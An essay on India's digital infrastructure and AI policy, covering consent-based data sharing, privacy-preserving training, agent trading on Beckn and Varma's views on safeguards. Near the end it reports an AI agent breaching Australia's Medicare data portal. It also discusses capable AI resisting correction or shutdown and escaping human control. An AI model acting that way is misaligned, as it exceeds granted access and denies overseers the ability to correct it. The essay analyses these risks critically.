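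The best reason to train models in India is therefore insurance. People who have trained a 105-billion-parameter model can check a foreign one for faults, adapt it, and keep developing its last open version if new releases stop. This requires steady funding for a few capable teams, which is much cheaper than trying to match Alphabet. But Jaspreet Bindra, founder of the consultancy AI & Beyond, warns against making the budget too small, telling Business Today, "Sometimes we take too much pride in frugality."

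### Voice, language data and shared computing

Varma expects Indians to use AI mainly by talking to it. He told AIM that UPI would "go through the roof" if people could pay by voice, and urged entrepreneurs to treat voice as a completely new way of using computers. Raghavan agrees, saying that the last step of a sale or a service in India almost always takes place in speech and in a local language.

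Other people did most of the language work. In 2024, ARTPARK, a technology centre at the Indian Institute of Science, was preparing to release 16,000 hours of spontaneous speech from 80 districts. It had collected the recordings for Project Vaani, part of Bhashini, the IT ministry's programme for AI in Indian languages. Kumar co-founded AI4Bharat, an open-source group at IIT Madras that researches Indian-language AI. Sarvam says it also worked with AI4Bharat on plans for three models: a large one for reasoning, a small one for live conversation and a compact one that runs on a device.

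In 2024, as EkStep's chief technology officer, Varma was working on Open Cloud Compute, a project of the People+ai group that aims to let developers rent computing power from many providers through common standards, much as a UPI app can reach any bank. He later included this idea, as "democratised compute", in his list for AI. China is pursuing a state-led version of the idea. Palit and Kaur describe the China Computing Net, which a state-backed laboratory is building with Huawei to distribute computing power like a public utility. It can combine different kinds of chips, which is useful when American export controls make the best ones scarce.

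Takshashila's essay outlines how a voice service for farmers could work without a very large model. Suppose a farmer photographs a damaged leaf and asks aloud what is eating her crop. A small language model turns her question into a request the rest of the system can handle. A separate image model, trained on local crops and diseases, identifies the pest and finds a remedy. The language model then puts the answer into her language, and the phone reads it out.

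Each hand-over between models can add errors. If the first model interprets nine questions in ten correctly and the second correctly identifies nine pests in ten, only about 81 farmers in 100 get the right answer, assuming the errors are independent. A better general-purpose model would help with the first step but not much with the second, which requires people to photograph and label diseased plants district by district. Takshashila says many of these datasets don't exist yet.

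Businesses already use voice AI on a large scale, but spending on AI is still small. Gnani.ai, another Indian developer, told Business Today that it served more than 200 companies and handled tens of millions of voice interactions a day. Hemant Mohapatra, whose firm has invested in Sarvam, estimated Indian companies' spending on AI in early 2026 at tens of millions of dollars, or the low hundreds of millions at most. By that measure, the boom in use that Varma predicted had barely begun, even though Indian companies could already choose among American, Chinese and Indian models.

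## Consent, AI agents and the control of AI

Most of the data Varma wants AI to use describes people, and he thinks it should belong to them. On *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing*, he called data "a soil to build people's lives on" rather than an oil to extract. In *The Future of DPI (Keynote Address)* (2025), according to a published summary, he criticised the usual practice of institutions passing records to one another. He would rather people kept signed records in a digital wallet and chose who saw them.

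### One loan application

India's main attempt to give people this control is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a design for sharing personal data with consent. iSPIRT conceived it in 2016, the government think tank NITI Aayog published a draft in 2020, and the first working version, the Account Aggregator network, followed in 2021, according to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy*.

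Suppose a fruit seller applies to an online lender. The lender asks an account aggregator, a licensed go-between, for six months of her bank transactions. The aggregator shows her the request and, if she agrees, creates a digital record of her consent that states the purpose, which data the lender may have and for how long. Her bank checks this record, encrypts the transactions and sends them through the aggregator, which can't read them. According to BIS, the aggregator isn't allowed to store the data or use it for anything else. When the consent expires, or she withdraws it, the lender can't fetch any more data. A larger business could also share the invoices it files for sales tax, an example from NITI Aayog's *DEPA Executive Summary* (2020).

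Expiry doesn't delete the data the lender already has, though. iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing* acknowledges that neither the customer nor her bank can see whether a lender keeps the data too long or searches it for ways to sell her other things. It proposes letting the lender's model process the data only inside a sealed computing environment, which returns an answer in a fixed format and then discards the data. A bank and a financial technology company ran more than two million checks this way in two weeks. The checks only showed whether the company's customers already had accounts at the bank, so they are evidence that the method is fast enough, but not yet that it works for lending.

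### Training AI on protected data

On 30 October 2026 the IT ministry released a draft handbook for a second branch, DEPA for AI Training, as reported in Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026). It covers records in bulk, with identifying details removed, from hospitals, banks and public agencies. Say that three hospitals let a start-up train a model to find tumours in their brain scans:

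1. The hospitals and the start-up sign an electronic contract, which software can read and enforce. It fixes the purpose, the data and the privacy limits.
2. Each hospital uploads its scans in encrypted form to a "confidential clean room", a protected area of a processor that even the cloud company running the machine can't look into.
3. The processor produces a cryptographic proof that it is running the approved code. Only then can the clean room decrypt the scans.
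4. The code trains the model. The model and a log of what happened leave the room, and the scans don't.

A sealed room isn't enough, because a model can memorise its training data and reveal it later. This is where differential privacy comes in. It adds random noise during training so that the result would look nearly the same whether or not any one patient had taken part. Formally, a training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results,

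Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the "privacy budget" and δ is a very small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. A lower ε means more privacy, but also more noise and usually a less accurate model.

The strength of the privacy guarantee depends on ε. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain patient's scan was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, studying the model could raise that to at most 73% if ε is 1, 95% if it is 3, and 99.995% if it is 10, which is hardly a guarantee. According to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Preserving the privacy of AI training data*, guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, favours values below 1, but many real systems use 1 to 10. Actual attacks tend to do worse than the theoretical limit, and tests have found useful protection at 3. Each training run on the same scans also weakens the protection, and in the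 worst case ten runs at ε = 1 protect patients no better than one run at 10.

The system is at an early stage. The code page for iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* describes the software as unfinished and warns against using it in production. *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reports that pilots in finance and health care are still only planned. The handbook's figure of $500 billion in potential value by 2030 is therefore still a hope.

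Varma's role was designing the Account Aggregator network. The extension to AI training came from other iSPIRT volunteers, and Varma isn't named as an author of the writing about it. Sharad Sharma, Gaurav Aggarwal, Umakant Soni and Sunu Engineer wrote early posts about the extension, and Kapil Vaswani, Sarang Galada and others have since written about the technology.

The extension is also hard to reconcile with his principle, because the hospital decides whether to offer the scans and nobody asks the patient. iSPIRT has a good argument for this. In 2004 a Canadian stroke registry required each patient's consent, and few gave it. Of those who did, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest. A model trained only on patients who consented would have learned about the milder strokes.

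But this is an argument against asking everyone to opt in, and a hospital could still let patients opt out. Critics of the handbook complained that it benefits institutions and model builders and overlooks the people whose data is used. iSPIRT replied that "data collaboratives" could bargain for those people. Yet in an earlier post, iSPIRT expected most collaboratives to be for-profit firms that collect money from model builders and pass it to data providers, in this case the hospitals. Unless someone includes the patients in the contract, the data in effect belongs to the hospital.

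### Techno-legal regulation

DEPA is an example of what its designers call techno-legal regulation, in which the law sets the required outcome and technical systems help enforce it. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* describes a law that would require privacy in AI training and let developers choose differential privacy or something better.

The government has taken up the idea. A government report on AI governance proposed it, as the Internet Governance Project (2025) noted. In January 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Davos meeting that standalone laws were not enough (News On AIR, *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach*, 2026). A month later the principal scientific adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, asked developers to build in the safeguards at the design stage (Rediff, *AI Legal Safeguards*).

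The volunteers mainly argue, in iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, that India has too few judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people by hand. This is persuasive for rules a computer can check, such as whether a consent has expired or a privacy budget has run out, but much less so for a rule like "treat borrowers fairly". iSPIRT suggests comparing a dataset's make-up with an official baseline, but a model can learn to treat people unfairly even from a dataset that matches the baseline.

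The doubters include friendly critics such as Rahul Matthan, who wrote the Carnegie paper on packaged DPI with Varma. He questioned whether technical records could establish who is liable when AI does harm, and iSPIRT wrote its FAQ largely to answer him. Even with the technical approach, officials still have to make policy, which is slow work. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. By 6 December it was late, and the ministry was citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

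Varma should not be credited with iSPIRT's whole theory. The closest view attributed to him is that rules should govern the quality of AI services, not the technology. That approach would work well enough for a chatbot that gives farmers bad advice, but less well for a model that could do damage before anyone sells it as a service.

### Consent under pressure, and the state's exemptions

The fruit seller's consent is weaker than it looks in the diagram, because she has run out of cash and probably won't get the loan if she refuses the request. iSPIRT concedes that people face too many requests, in terms they don't fully understand. DEPA improves on a blanket "I agree" because the permission is narrow and she can withdraw it, but it can't ensure that she has another lender who asks for less data.

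The state often doesn't need consent to process personal data. The DPDP Act, India's data protection law of 2023, lists "certain legitimate uses" for which organisations don't need consent, including state welfare, employment, legal obligations and medical emergencies. Singh (2026), in *The consent that was not*, accepts that a hospital can't stop to collect a signature in an emergency, but worries that the exceptions together are wide enough to undermine the consent requirement. She points to the test the Supreme Court set in 2017, under which any limit on privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Chakravarty (2026), in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*, also criticises processing by the state without consent.

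So a small lender needs the fruit seller's permission to see her transactions, but a welfare department may not need her permission to process her data when deciding whether she gets rations. The department's decision can hurt her more than the lender's, as the cancelled ration cards in Telangana showed.

iSPIRT's proposed "AI Chain" also raises worries about surveillance. It is a tamper-evident log that would connect a person's identifier to their data, their consent and the models that used it. iSPIRT's volunteers say the log could hold only descriptions of events and give each service a different identifier for the same person, which would make the records hard to link. These precautions are sensible, but cryptography can't stop a government from authorising itself to open a record, even if it can show that someone opened it. The volunteers admit that people in power who got around the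 access checks could use tracking data to build a surveillance state.

Varma doesn't discuss the state's exemptions or surveillance in his podcast interview, and the summary of his 2025 keynote doesn't include a response to either. Sujith Nair, one of his closest colleagues, who worked on Aadhaar and created the Beckn protocol with Varma and Nandan Nilekani, gives a partial answer in *Open Networks* (Schneider, 2025). He says that if one provider tracks people, another will see an opportunity in offering privacy. That may be true of payment apps, but people who depend on a government welfare department can't switch to a competitor.

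### How an agent could sell solar power

Beckn began in late 2018 as a plan for what Nair called "a mobility UPI", which would connect passengers with any form of transport. The team then noticed that finding a ride and finding groceries follow the same pattern, and made the protocol general. Varma had regretted tying UPI to one institution and one purpose, and Beckn is tied to neither.

A household with solar panels shows how an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for someone, could use it. The prices here are invented. The household has 10 spare units of electricity, which the power company would buy for 3 rupees each. A nearby bakery pays the company 8 rupees a unit.

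1. **Discover.** The bakery's agent asks the network for 10 units between noon and two o'clock. The household's agent, on a different app, replies with an offer at 7 rupees.
2. **Negotiate.** The bakery's agent offers 5.50. The owner has told her agent to accept nothing below 5, and the two settle on 6.
3. **Contract.** Both sides confirm the amount, time, price and terms of payment.
4. **Fulfil.** The panels feed the grid, the meters record the flow, and the bakery pays 60 rupees through UPI.

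The household earns 60 rupees instead of 30 and the bakery saves 20, before any charge for using the wires.

Before strangers' agents can do this safely, the bakery needs proof that the agent acts for the household that owns the meter. Nair says Beckn networks don't need an identity system, so each network would have to decide what proof it accepts, perhaps a record signed by the power company.

Both agents also need limits on what they may commit to. The bank is the safest place to enforce a spending cap. The customer could sign a permission like the one UPI uses for recurring payments, and the bank could refuse any payment beyond it, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

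Agents also raise the question of who is liable when a trade falls short. If clouds roll in and only 6 units arrive, the bakery has to buy the other 4 at 8 rupees each instead of 6, which leaves it 8 rupees worse off. The contract can say that the household pays. It is harder to say who should pay if the agent ignored the weather forecast, since that could be the fault of the owner, the app or the company that trained the model. A court or a regulator will have to decide, because a common message format doesn't settle who is at fault.

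Agents may also enter systems without permission. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A bank's spending cap would stop an agent that ignored its instructions from overspending, but not one that broke into the bank. iSPIRT admits that its AI Chain has a similar limit, since anyone outside the chain can ignore its guardrails.

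Varma's most ambitious plan, the Finternet, would give an agent access to far more. The idea, which he developed with others, is a common layer for finance in which people would hold money, property and records as digital tokens. Shared ledgers would prevent anyone from selling the same asset twice. The household could then perhaps borrow against its panels as easily as it sells their power, but it could also lose them through one bad instruction.

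### What ONDC has delivered

The main test of Beckn so far is ONDC, India's open network for shopping, food, transport and logistics. By Nair's count, it had handled 300 million transactions in total by October 2025. UPI now handles that many payments in about nine hours. People pay for things more often than they order them online, so the comparison is a bit unfair, but it shows how far ONDC is from the "UPI for commerce" Nair first pitched. The total doesn't show whether trade grew or shrank in 2026, or whether small sellers earned more than they would have on Amazon.

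Ride-hailing gives better evidence. Drivers in Bengaluru asked Nair for Beckn because they couldn't set their own prices on Uber. Nair says about half a million drivers now keep the whole fare and pay a software fee of roughly 25 to 33 US cents a day. An earlier attempt in Kerala never grew much, and he suspects its organisers spent too much effort on governance. These are a founder's own figures, but an open network seems able to cut out an expensive middleman where the sellers are organised and want it badly.

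Agents could bring the middleman back. Nair notes that the big AI companies are writing their own protocols, including one from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe for purchases made by agents. He thinks Beckn's five years and 300 million transactions make it very difficult to bypass. That seems optimistic, because if most people buy through one company's assistant, that company can choose the protocol, and sellers will follow the customers.

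### Varma on AI safeguards

Concentrated power is the AI risk Varma talks about most. When the host of *Trust Me, I Know What I'm Doing* asked him in 2025 what safeguards AI needed, he said that nothing can stop people from pushing technology forward. He therefore wanted wealth, knowledge and opportunity to reach people beyond the very top, communities and countries to keep reasonable control over their own future, and hundreds of companies to compete so that the world doesn't depend on one. With those in place, he said, the balance "should be okay."

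He also trusts the market to restrain AI companies, because a firm that mistreats its customers will lose them. But the Australians whose health system the agent broke into were not using it, so they couldn't punish OpenAI by taking their business elsewhere.

Many AI researchers worry that a very capable system could pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and resist correction or shutdown because either would interfere with those goals. Varma's three aims don't address this. Sharing the benefits of such a system fairly wouldn't make it controllable. He uses "control" to mean people's power over their own affairs in a world run by a few companies, not human power over the AI itself. Competition could increase the risk, since more developers could build such a system by mistake and each would have less time for safety tests. He would probably reply that diversity makes a society resilient,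 as he says it does India. Diversity protects well against one company failing, but less well against a flaw that many companies' models share.

Other parts of his work are more useful here than his answer. He said on the podcast that society should move in small, low-risk steps, and UPI started with small payments. An agent could likewise start with a cap of a few hundred rupees, which could be raised if it proves reliable. But this works only if people can stop between steps, which he doubts they can do with AI. His rule of planning for recovery has the same problem, because recovery may be impossible once a system has escaped human control.
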